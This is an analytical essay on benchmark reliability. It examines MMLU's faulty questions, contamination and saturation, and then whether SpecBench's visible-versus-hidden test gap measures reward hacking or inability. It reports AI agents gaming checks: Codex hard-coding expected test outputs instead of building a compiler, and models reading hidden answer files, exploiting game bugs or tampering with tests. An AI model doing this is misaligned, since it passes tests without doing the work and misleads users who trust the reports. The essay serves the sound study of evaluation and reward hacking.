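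Their results for human sexuality have a bigger problem. GPT-4 scored 91% on the whole subject and 43% on its sound questions, but the experts found faults in only 17 of the 100 questions they checked. Removing those could not lower the score that much, even if GPT-4 had answered all 17 correctly. The two figures probably come from different test runs, or one of them is an error. The count of faulty questions is much better evidence than these changes in rank.

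Even the count of faulty questions depends on judgement. Three annotators compared their labels in five subjects, and their agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Evidence from 2024 suggests that software cannot yet replace annotators. Gema and colleagues asked four leading models to find the faults and judged the results too poor for cleaning the exam.

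An analyst can still use the experts' labels to remove most of the faults, by scoring both models only on the 5,362 questions the experts passed. Switching to MMLU-Pro does not have the same effect, because it still contains some of the original errors.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. MMLU is especially exposed because its questions came from free online sources, and the whole exam has been online since 2020. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

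Reddy and Karmakar took nine questions from each subject, 513 in total, and searched the web for each one. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained both more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

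The search was not very reliable. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested several search services on 229 questions that people had also looked up by hand. With Tavily, the service that Reddy and Karmakar used, an automated check agreed with the human verdict 58% of the time, while always answering "it is online" would have agreed 54% of the time. The best service, Google, reached 71% and still missed many questions that people had found. The share of MMLU questions that are online could therefore be well above 13.8%. Finding a question online also doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it.

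Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about four points to a typical score, and 5.4 points in science and engineering. They calculated these gains rather than measuring them, by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed 0.4, so the estimates depend directly on the choice of 0.4.

Their second experiment is more informative because it measures how much scores change when questions are reworded. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways, once as a plain paraphrase and once with indirect descriptions in place of names. For instance, a question might describe a treaty by what it ended instead of naming it. A model's score may fall on these versions if it has memorised the original wording, but should otherwise stay about the same. The average score of the six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and to 54.5% on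 the indirect versions.

| Model | Original | Indirect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 49.0% | -3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% | -3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% | -6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 62.5% | -14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% | -14.6 |

The spread in the last column matters more than the average for comparing models. Llama-3.3-70B led GPT-4o by 18 points on the original questions but by only three on the indirect ones. If memorised wording caused that drop, most of Llama's lead on the original questions did not reflect greater knowledge.

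But there are other possible causes. Indirect questions may be harder because they take an extra step to understand. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model that did no worse on them, which suggests that its own wording suited it. The samples are also small. If rewording switches a quarter of a model's answers between right and wrong, chance alone will typically move its score by about five points on 100 questions. The drops of nearly 20 points in law and ethics come from about 17 questions each, so they amount to three or four more wrong answers per model. The average drop is 7.0 points in Reddy and Karmakar's results by model and 11.5 in their results by subject, although both should cover the same answers.

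In a third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong option or a word in the question and asked the models to supply it. By their criteria, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. Much of that comes from the missing words, which the models filled in correctly 47% of the time on average. Language models learn to do something similar in training, so a correct word is weak evidence that a model has seen the sentence before. The models also reproduced 14% of the wrong options exactly. This is better evidence of exposure because wrong options are harder to predict, although some can be guessed from the others, as when a list contains "I only", "II only" and "both".

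Gema and colleagues found another possible sign of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest the models may have memorised the key's wrong answers, since a model should not be able to work those out. However, most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one correct option, and a model can match the key on those without having seen it.

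It is very likely that the models have seen some of MMLU, but nobody has a good estimate of how many points this adds to their scores. Seven points is a reasonable estimate of how far a score can fall when the questions are reworded, whether or not contamination causes the drop. The best protection against contamination is a set of new questions that no model can have seen. Reddy and Karmakar report that scores fell and the ranking changed when other researchers rebuilt MMLU as MMLU-CF, with strict checks against contamination.

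A developer can also raise a model's score without using any of the test questions, by training it on many similar ones. UnifiedQA, for example, beat the much larger GPT-3 after such training. Contamination checks would not detect this, because the training is legitimate and the model does improve at answering such questions. However, the gain is only weak evidence that the model is better at other kinds of work.

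### Answering without the question

In a multiple-choice exam, the options can give the answer away. Balepur and colleagues describe a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which exploits a flaw in the question. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of and choose the can because the question is probably about recycling, which uses the knowledge the question was meant to test.

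To separate the two cases, Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options, and asked them to choose an answer and guess the question. If the models chose correctly but guessed a question with a different meaning from the real one, the researchers counted the item as flawed. A high score on the options alone is therefore a warning, but doesn't prove that an exam is bad.

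Skill at eliminating wrong options could raise a model's score by several points. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses the rest. On average it will score 85% if it guesses at random among all four options, 86.7% if it can always rule out one wrong option, and 90% if it can always rule out two. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore score five points apart. In practice the difference is probably smaller, since eliminating an option often takes some knowledge of the subject. MMLU also has the advantage that its questions come mostly from real exams, and Balepur and colleagues found that flaws are more common in questions written by crowdworkers or by software.

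MMLU-Pro should reduce the problem, since random guessing among ten options earns only 10%. But a language model wrote the additional wrong options, and Balepur and colleagues found that some are implausible and others are correct. A model that can rule out five wrong options has a one in five chance of guessing right. The most direct check is to run each model once with the questions hidden and see how far it scores above 25% on MMLU or 10% on MMLU-Pro.

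### Saturation and sampling error

Even with perfect questions and identical settings, a score would depend partly on which questions happened to be in the exam. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that answers 90% of MMLU's 14,042 test questions correctly has a score with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. The difference between two such models, if their scores are treated as independent, has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.36 points. A gap has to be about twice that, or 0.7 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. This threshold rises quickly as tests get smaller.

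| Questions | Gap needed at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.7 points |
| 5,362 (sound questions in MMLU-Redux) | 1.1 points |
| 513 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 8.3 points |

Two models' MMLU scores are not independent, because the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. An analyst who has the individual answers can use this to calculate a smaller standard error for the gap between the scores, since only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. If those make up 6% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is √(0.06 / 14,042), or about 0.2 points, and a gap of about 0.4 points is statistically significant at the 5% level. Published scores do not allow this calculation, which is another reason to run the models again.

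MMLU has enough questions by either calculation, but it is saturated. Among the 21 recent models with a published MMLU score, the middle 80% lie within 6.2 points of one another, compared with 14.4 points for the 47 models with an MMLU-Pro score. Zhu and colleagues ranked 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely developers of strong models use them. MMLU ranked 126th and MMLU-Pro 57th.

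The 6.2-point range among recent models is still almost nine times the 0.7-point difference needed to exceed sampling error, so MMLU could in principle sort them into several groups. But a change in test settings shifted some small models' scores by six to eight points, and rewording the questions lowered two larger models' scores by nearly 15. Errors half that size could reorder most of the recent models. The gap between 88% and 91% would be statistically significant, but it could come entirely from the test code or from memorised questions.

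Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how this happens to any fixed exam. They write the power of question j to separate models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the leading models, and z is how far the question has leaked into training or become predictable in some other way. The function φ has its peak at zero, so a question separates models best when its difficulty matches their capability. As models improve, the easy questions stop separating them and only the hardest ones still carry information. This is an assumption about exams in general, not a finding from MMLU data, but it fits the way the scores have bunched together.

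Some of the MMLU questions that look hardest are just faulty. A model that scores 90% gets about 1,400 questions wrong. If its answers differ from the answer key on half of the 910 faulty questions, those account for about a third of its errors. For a model that scores 95%, the same number of mismatches would account for about two-thirds. As scores rise, the differences between models depend more on how they happen to answer faulty questions.

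All of these errors would also weaken the correlation between MMLU scores and any other measure, such as a shortcut rate. The error sizes in the table below are rough, and several come from small or old tests, but readers can use them to choose which checks to make before trusting a gap of a few points.

| Fault | How it shows | Typical size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different exam or tester | Name of the exam or origin of the score differs between models | Five points or more between MMLU and MMLU-Pro | Use one exam and one tester for all models |
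| Different test settings | One model has several scores, or a strong model scores near 25% | Up to 6 to 8 points for small models on 300 questions; probably less for strong models on the full exam | Run all models with the same code, then shuffle the answers and repeat |
| Faulty questions | Even an expert could not reach 100% | 3 to 6 points off the maximum score; usually under 0.3 points on a gap | Score only the questions that MMLU-Redux marks as sound |
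| Contamination | Score falls when the wording changes | 7 points on average, from none to 15, partly for other reasons | Use new or reworded questions |
| Clues in the options | Model beats guessing with the question hidden | Not established for MMLU; up to 5 points in the worked example | Test each model on the options alone |
| Sampling error | Gap is small for the number of questions | 0.7 points at 90% on the full exam | Compare the models question by question |
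| Saturation | Most models score within a few points of one another | Middle 80% of recent models within 6.2 points | Use a harder test |

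## Telling shortcuts apart from inability in the SpecBench study

Comparable MMLU scores place models close together only on the horizontal axis of the plot in SpecBench. The vertical axis is meant to show reward hacking, but a model that never cheats can also do badly on it because it isn't a good enough programmer.

### How the benchmark works

A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it edit files and run commands. Agents can write more code than a developer has time to read, so developers often judge the code by whether it passes automated tests. Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI published SpecBench in May 2026 to measure how misleading those tests can be.

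SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks (the published list has 31 entries). For each task, an agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and must build a complete program. The smallest task is a parser for the data format JSON, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution. The largest is an operating system kernel, at 110,000 lines. The others include a spreadsheet, a database, a C compiler and emulators for old game consoles.

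Zhao and colleagues also wrote tests that the agent never sees. The whole benchmark has about 1,750 visible tests and 2,750 hidden ones. A visible test checks one feature, while most hidden tests combine several. In the database task, one visible test might check whether the program can join two tables, and another whether it can group rows. A hidden test could run a query that joins employees with departments, groups the result by a column from the joined table and filters the groups.

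After each step, an outer search program runs the visible tests and uses the score to choose which version of the code the agent should work on next. It also runs the hidden tests, but only records those results and doesn't use them to choose. The default search program, AIDE, keeps a tree of versions and can return to an earlier one if a later one scores worse.

The result for a finished program is its reward hacking gap:

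gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The argument for calling this gap reward hacking is that the agent has the specification. Zhao and colleagues hold that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, and that the reference solution passes both the visible and the hidden tests. An agent that worked from the specification could therefore pass them all. An agent whose program passes only the visible tests has satisfied those tests instead of the specification.

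Even if the tests can be passed, some honest agents may be unable to pass them. A student who owns the textbook could in principle answer every exam question, but a poor result doesn't show that she only memorised the practice paper. She may have studied the whole book and not understood it.

### The plot against MMLU

The frontier agents all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, yet the gap persisted. It was larger for smaller models and smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. Zhao and colleagues concluded that capability reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. As mentioned earlier, they treated MMLU as only a "coarse proxy" for capability.

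The study covers few models. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's agent Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and various other models in OpenCode, an open-source agent. They cite documentation for six models that fit the last group, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba, which suggests about eight models in all. Any correlation across so few models has a wide margin of error. The study includes over 2,000 runs, but repeated runs of a model make the estimate of its gap more precise without adding another model to the comparison.

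Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The kernel is about 73 times as long as the JSON parser, so on this trend its gap would be about 52 points larger. Agents may take more shortcuts on long tasks, but long programs are also harder to write, because more parts have to work together and because in SpecBench they tend to be in C, which is less forgiving than Python. Seven of the nine shortest tasks are in Python and the other two in C, while eight of the nine longest are in C and none is in Python.

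The same doubt applies to the plot against MMLU. A weaker model could show a large gap because it is more prone to taking shortcuts or because it has difficulty with the work.

### Why the gap follows ability

Let V be a model's visible pass rate, H its hidden pass rate and G its gap, so that G = V − H. The difference between the gaps of two models is then

G₁ − G₂ = (V₁ − V₂) − (H₁ − H₂)

If both models pass nearly all the visible tests, V₁ − V₂ is close to zero, so the difference between their gaps is roughly the second model's hidden pass rate minus the first's. Each model's gap is then roughly 100% minus its hidden pass rate, which is the share of hidden tests its program fails.

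In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues observe that weaker models get visible scores comparable to those of stronger models but substantially lower hidden scores. If the visible scores were exactly equal, the correlation between MMLU and the gap between visible and hidden scores would be the correlation between MMLU and the hidden pass rate with the sign reversed. A plot of the gap against MMLU would look almost the same if its vertical axis showed hidden tests failed instead.

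The hidden pass rate is a fairly demanding measure of programming ability. Models that do well on one broad test tend to do well on others, so models with higher MMLU scores should pass more hidden tests and have smaller gaps. The plot would therefore slope downwards even if no model took shortcuts.

Two hypothetical models show how far the gap can mislead. Each attempts 20 tasks and passes 97% of the visible tests on every task. The weaker model always tries its best to solve the task. The stronger one does so on 18 tasks, but on the other two it stores the expected answers to the visible tests and prints them.

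| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it cheats | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Hidden pass rate on honest tasks | 55% | 85% |
| Hidden pass rate on tasks where it cheats | – | 0% |
| Average hidden pass rate | 55% | 76.5% |
| Average gap | 42 points | 20.5 points |

The stronger model's gap is less than half the weaker model's, even though only the stronger model cheats. Their gaps, plotted against MMLU scores, would look like evidence that capability reduces reward hacking.

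The example doesn't show that SpecBench's models behave this way, and they may well cheat less as they improve. But the gap would look much the same whether they did or not, so it can't show which is true.

### A broken program has no gap

A program that fails every test has visible and hidden pass rates of zero, so the gap between them is also zero, the same as for a perfect program. In the study's C compiler task, the gaps of programs written by agents under AIDE ranged from 0 points, for programs that didn't work, to 99, for programs that looked up stored answers. The median was 55.

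The gap therefore has to rise before it falls as ability increases from nothing to perfection. A simple model of an honest programmer illustrates this. Suppose each feature of a program works with probability p, and faults in different features are independent. A visible test checks one feature, so the visible pass rate is p. If a hidden test needs three features to work at once, the hidden pass rate is p³, and the gap is p − p³.

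| Visible pass rate (p) | Hidden pass rate (p³) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 3% | 27 |
| 60% | 22% | 38 |
| 90% | 73% | 17 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

The gap is largest when a little under 60% of the features work. An honest programmer who goes from 30% of features working to 60% will therefore seem to hack more, and one who goes from 90% to 99% will seem to hack much less. The last two rows also show that a modest difference in visible scores can accompany a larger difference in the gap, because a test that needs three features fails if any one of them is broken.

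This makes it hard to choose which models to include when plotting the gap against MMLU. MMLU is most reliable for comparing models that differ widely, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. But GPT-3 would probably fail almost everything in SpecBench and get a gap near zero, which would make it look like the model that reward hacks the least. Leaving out models that can't pass the visible tests avoids this problem, but the remaining models are mostly recent ones whose MMLU scores are too close together to rank them reliably.

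### What was wrong with the programs

Pass rates alone can't distinguish cheating from failure, but inspecting the programs can help. Zhao and colleagues inspected a selection by hand and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs that failed in unusual cases, programs whose features worked separately but not together, and deliberate exploits.

The clearest exploit came from Codex in the C compiler task. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. Codex instead wrote a table of about 2,900 lines containing the expected outputs of the visible test programs, and its "compiler" looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Inability alone would not produce this result, and the gap between the two pass rates made the exploit immediately apparent.

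Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program, AIDE, discarded it in favour of Codex's lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. A developer who ran the same model once and kept its first working version might never have seen the exploit.

A database program shows the far more common kind of failure. It passed all the visible tests but about 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece worked alone, but they shared no record of which column belonged to which table, so a query that needed all three failed. Zhao and colleagues write that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking" and attribute the failure to the agent working on one feature-level check after another.

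The simple model with independent faults would predict no gap for this program, since every feature worked. The fault was in the connections between features, which the visible tests didn't check. Designing those connections is a large part of what makes software engineering difficult, and a beginner who tried hard could easily write the same program.

Deliberate exploits were rare in the sorted programs, and failures to combine features accounted for much more of the gap. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs with isolated features than stronger models did. This is the study's most direct evidence about why the gap shrinks with capability. It suggests that stronger models are better at engineering, but it doesn't show that they were less willing to cheat.

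For this comparison, Zhao and colleagues divided the models into stronger and weaker by their scores on SWE-bench, not MMLU. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real problems in existing software. Although it has faults, it is closer to the work in question than a multiple-choice exam is. But that similarity makes it less surprising that models good at repairing programs are good at writing them. The breakdown by SWE-bench score also can't confirm the MMLU plot, since the two measures may rank the models differently.

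A study of deliberate shortcuts would need to compare how often stronger and weaker models write exploits. When exploits are rare, this comparison requires many programs. If one group of 100 programs contained two exploits and another contained five, chance could easily account for the difference.

Inability can also distort a count of exploits, since finding an exploit takes some skill. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to train open models to exploit faulty checks on their code. Models from Meta's Llama family were much less capable of finding exploits, even when the researchers prompted them to look. A count of zero for a weak model could therefore reflect either honesty or a failure to find any exploits.

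### One word for several kinds of failure

Zhao and colleagues call both the lookup table and the disjointed database "reward hacking". *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how safety evaluations fail, gives some support for this. It lists neglect of unmeasured qualities as a mechanism of reward hacking, alongside exploitation of visible test cases. An agent that makes every feature pass its own test but neglects how the features fit together could be an example of such neglect.

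But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against pooling these mechanisms into one rate, and declines to infer a general effect of scale from differences between models' reward hacking rates. SpecBench's average gap pools them. Suppose 3% of a model's programs are lookup tables with a gap of 97 points, and 40% have isolated features and a gap of 50. The lookup tables add about 3 points to the average gap, and the isolated features add 20. If 6% of a newer model's programs are lookup tables but only 30% have isolated features, its average gap will be about 2 points smaller even though it cheats twice as often.

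Other researchers look for exploits directly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) had a language model judge whether agents had cheated on programming problems. They found that hidden tests added very little to its verdicts in clear cases.

Some evidence links large gaps to deliberate shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and compares each result on public data with the result on data the agent hasn't seen. The typical gap was significantly larger in runs that a judge labelled as reward hacking. However, most runs did at least slightly worse on the unseen data, whether or not they involved hacking. The judge had also seen the scores on that data, so *BAITBENCH* treats the larger gap as a check that its labels are coherent, not as independent validation.

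A large gap is a good reason to read the program. A model's average gap is much weaker evidence of how often it cheated, because the average also includes gaps from honest failures.

### What happened when agents saw more tests

One experiment in SpecBench comes closer to separating shortcuts from inability. Adding visible tests of the connections between features should help an agent that neglects those connections only because no visible test checks them, but it shouldn't much help an agent that can't build them.

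Zhao and colleagues compared three sets of visible tests while keeping the hidden tests the same. The first set contained the usual single-feature tests. The second added tests that combine features, and the third added combinations about as difficult as the hidden ones.

Showing the agent tests of combined features had very different effects across tasks. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, rose by 25 points in the C compiler task, and barely changed in several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the feedback, and that they can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

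The database result is the study's best evidence for a shortcut in the broad sense. The agent could build most of the connections, but it did so only when the tests required them, although the specification was the same. However, the task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth nine points, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests in a single run. The gap also varies a lot on this task even when the tests don't change. It was 65 points for the disjointed program described above and 35 for the baseline in this experiment.

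For the tasks where the gap barely moved, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations are too difficult for the agents. That is plausible, but if the added tests count towards the visible pass rate, an honest agent that can't combine features would fail many of them, which would lower its visible pass rate and shrink the gap. A gap that stays the same could then mean that the agent passed the visible combination tests without solving the general problem, which looks more like a shortcut than inability. Telling which happened would require looking at the visible and hidden pass rates separately.

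The rise in the C compiler task is just as hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to more tests placing conflicting demands on closely connected code. An agent facing these demands might patch one visible test case after another and break the general design. Those patches would fall somewhere between a shortcut and a sincere attempt that struggles.

### A gap without any visible tests to game

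A compiler from outside the benchmark is another way to check what the gap measures. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of code under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it on a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed all of them. Nobody had optimised it for SpecBench, so it could not have been built to pass SpecBench's visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues ran both sets of tests on this compiler, which passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 points for agents working alone.

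Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives a function three values when the function takes two. Of the 299 hidden tests in this task, 61 check whether a compiler rejects such programs, while the 46 visible tests check individual language features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would pass the other 238 hidden tests, or about 80%. If it also passed all the visible tests, its gap would be about 20 points.

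Part of the gap in this task depends on whether the compiler's developers thought of a requirement that neither the visible tests nor the earlier collection covered, which has nothing to do with combining features. Zhao and colleagues still count this as reward hacking, because the developers had optimised the compiler against a collection that contained only valid programs. Goodhart's law does apply to that, and the omission is a real fault. But Zhao and colleagues also say that the gap came from the structure of the tests, not from the model's capability or the quality of the supervision. If the structure of the tests can produce a gap of this size under careful supervision, a gap of similar size is weak evidence that a model was inclined to cheat.

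### The agent software varies with the model

Each point on the plot represents a model and the software it ran in. GPT-5.2-Codex ran in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the other models in OpenCode. These programs give models different instructions and tools, and either could affect how thoroughly a model checks its work. If the models in OpenCode have larger gaps, OpenCode may be part of the reason.

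The amount of work per run may have differed too. Codex runs cost about $51 on average, Claude Code runs about $3 and OpenCode runs about $2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex's higher price per token, which is consistent with Codex and Claude Code runs both taking about an hour and a half. But if Codex also used more tokens, its model had more opportunity to improve a program or find an exploit.

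*BAITBENCH* has the same problem, since its agents also ran in their own software. As a partial check, it reran two models in OpenCode. GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. With only about 100 matched comparisons per model, the check could have missed an effect of several points, and the tasks were different from SpecBench's. Still, the results give no sign that agent software alone creates large differences between models.

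Zhao and colleagues varied the search program, which is separate from the model. They compared AIDE with two simpler methods, one that refines a single version step by step and one that always continues from the best version so far. The choice of method affected the gap less than the model's capability did. The search program is therefore less likely to explain the differences between models, though "capability" here again includes the ability to pass the hidden tests.

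SpecBench's public code can run Claude models in OpenCode as well as in Claude Code, so a researcher could run all the models in the same software and see whether their ranking changes. This more direct test would remove one confounder, but it would not separate shortcuts from inability, because it would still measure the same gap.

### What the gap means to a user

Zhao and colleagues have a good reply to much of this criticism. The person who commissioned the database sees a report that every test has passed, and she starts using the program. Some weeks later, a query about departments and salaries returns an error or a wrong total. Whether the agent took a shortcut or did its best makes little difference to her, because the report was misleading either way. She relied on the tests because she couldn't read all the code.

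The gap is a sensible measure for this purpose because it shows how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality. SpecBench warns her that the overstatement can be large even with leading agents and that it grows with the size of the job. If the plotted trend across models is right, she can trust a full set of passed tests somewhat more when the model behind the program is more capable. But a small gap doesn't prove that the program is correct because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the hidden tests are finite too.

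The cause matters when she decides what to do next. If the agent couldn't connect the features, a more capable model will probably produce a better database, and more visible tests may not help. If the agent aimed only at the tests, a more capable model might do the same thing more skilfully, making it harder for a reviewer to notice. That possibility is worth taking seriously because a leading coding model produced the lookup table after it had already written a real compiler.

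## What other studies find about capability and shortcuts

SpecBench infers reward hacking from the difference between two test scores. Other researchers check for it more directly by logging which files an agent opens, reading the code it submits, or planting a loophole and recording which models use it. Some find that more capable models take fewer shortcuts, some find that they take more, and some find no clear pattern.

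The oldest of these findings points in the opposite direction from SpecBench's. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) argued that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more, earning a higher reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. The agents were reinforcement-learning programs, which have only the reward to guide them. A language model can also read what the user wants, so the result may not apply to language models.

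### Different models on the same tasks

The most useful numbers come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on ordinary data and programming jobs. In one job, the agent has to search a large log for entries that meet certain conditions. This takes about eight commands, but a file left nearby already contains the answer. In another, the agent has to train a small statistical model and report the model's performance, but the visible checker accepts any plausible numbers. All 13 models ran in the same agent software, with a short prompt that doesn't mention cheating.

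Fixed rules flag a run if its log shows that the agent took an answer from such a file, tampered with a check, faked an intermediate step or did something similar. Separately, a grader recomputes the correct result on hidden data. Unlike SpecBench's gap, the exploit rate therefore doesn't rise just because a model is bad at the task. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found that 47 of the flags were right and no exploits had been missed in the unflagged runs.

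Each job also has a hard version, which appears in the last column.

| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
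| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Models with similar success rates can have different exploit rates, so capability alone doesn't determine how often models take shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 succeed almost equally often, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of standard runs and Opus in none. The three models with the lowest success rates all have exploit rates below 1%, and so do two of the four with the highest.

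Thaman finds that the way developers trained the models separates them much better. The five models whose later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning for reasoning (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero) have exploit rates of 6.8% or more. Models with a broader mix of training for safety and helpfulness have rates below 1%. However, Thaman seems to have drawn this division partly after seeing the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is classed as Anthropic's reasoning model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other kind, although Sonnet 4.5 can also reason at length.

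An agent that copies the right answer from the nearby file counts as both a success and an exploit, so cheating can raise the capability measure. Some of the rates also don't fit the number of runs. The experiment's description implies about 275 scored runs per model, or roughly 70 for each of the four types of job. One exploit in 70 runs would be 1.4%, yet DeepSeek-V3's rates by type of job are between 0.4% and 0.8%. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are therefore not meaningful, but the gap between 0% and 12% is far too large for this discrepancy to explain.

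EvilGenie, the benchmark that uses a language model as a judge, does find that more capable models generally hacked less. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave ten models 154 hard problems from programming contests and measured capability by the share each model solved. Each agent worked in a folder that also contained most of the tests and the script that runs them, so it could store the expected answers in its program or alter the tests. The pattern was clearest among Anthropic's reasoning models.

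That trend among Anthropic's models rests on at most four models, one of which, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked far more than the rest on problems with sound tests. Anthropic has said that this model tended to write code for particular test cases at least partly because its training rewarded doing so. If Anthropic then corrected the training, later Claude models would hack less even without being more capable. GPT-5 and o4-mini had the highest hacking rates on problems with faulty or overly strict tests. Across all ten models, hacking showed no significant trend over time.

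The choice of loophole also affects which models look worst. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of loophole in 21 text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and simulated negotiations. Software around each game records when a model uses a loophole, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions. The study covers 12 models, and five of them show how much the results vary. Each figure is the share of three-game sessions in which the model used the loophole at least once.

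| Model | Reads a hidden answer file | Exploits a bug in the rules | Reads the opponent's instructions | Edits what the opponent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs and the highest rate of editing the opponent's view. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. In their full results, the rank correlation across the 12 models between the rates for the hidden file and for the bug is only 0.08. A study of one kind of loophole, such as visible tests, may therefore rank models quite differently from a study of another.

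The same data show no clear relation between hacking and capability. When capability is measured as the share of games a model wins without hacking, its rank correlation with the average hack rate is 0.22, which could easily be chance with 12 models. This win rate is also an imperfect measure, because models hack more when a game is hard, so the games they play without hacking may be the easier ones.

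Some recorded hacks are also not clearly misconduct. The prompts gave the rules of the game but did not forbid the agent to look around the file system, and Roth and colleagues accept that some agents may have opened files out of curiosity. Other cases are clearer, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the move was a cheat before making it. When the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, all five models in that experiment hacked less, but none stopped completely.

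### The same models on harder tasks

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld point out a problem with their own result that affects any comparison of models on a fixed set of tasks. The same tasks are easier for a more capable model, so it may hack less only because it rarely gets stuck. On tasks that are hard for it, it may still hack as often as a weaker model does. If so, the falling rate means that hacking has moved to harder tasks.

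The hard versions in the Reward Hacking Benchmark test part of this idea. They add more data, false leads, tighter time and memory limits, and extra hidden checks, but keep the same exploits. Among runs that succeeded honestly, the median number of tool calls rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for models that started near zero are not individually statistically significant, but if difficulty had no effect and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would be 1 in 8,192.

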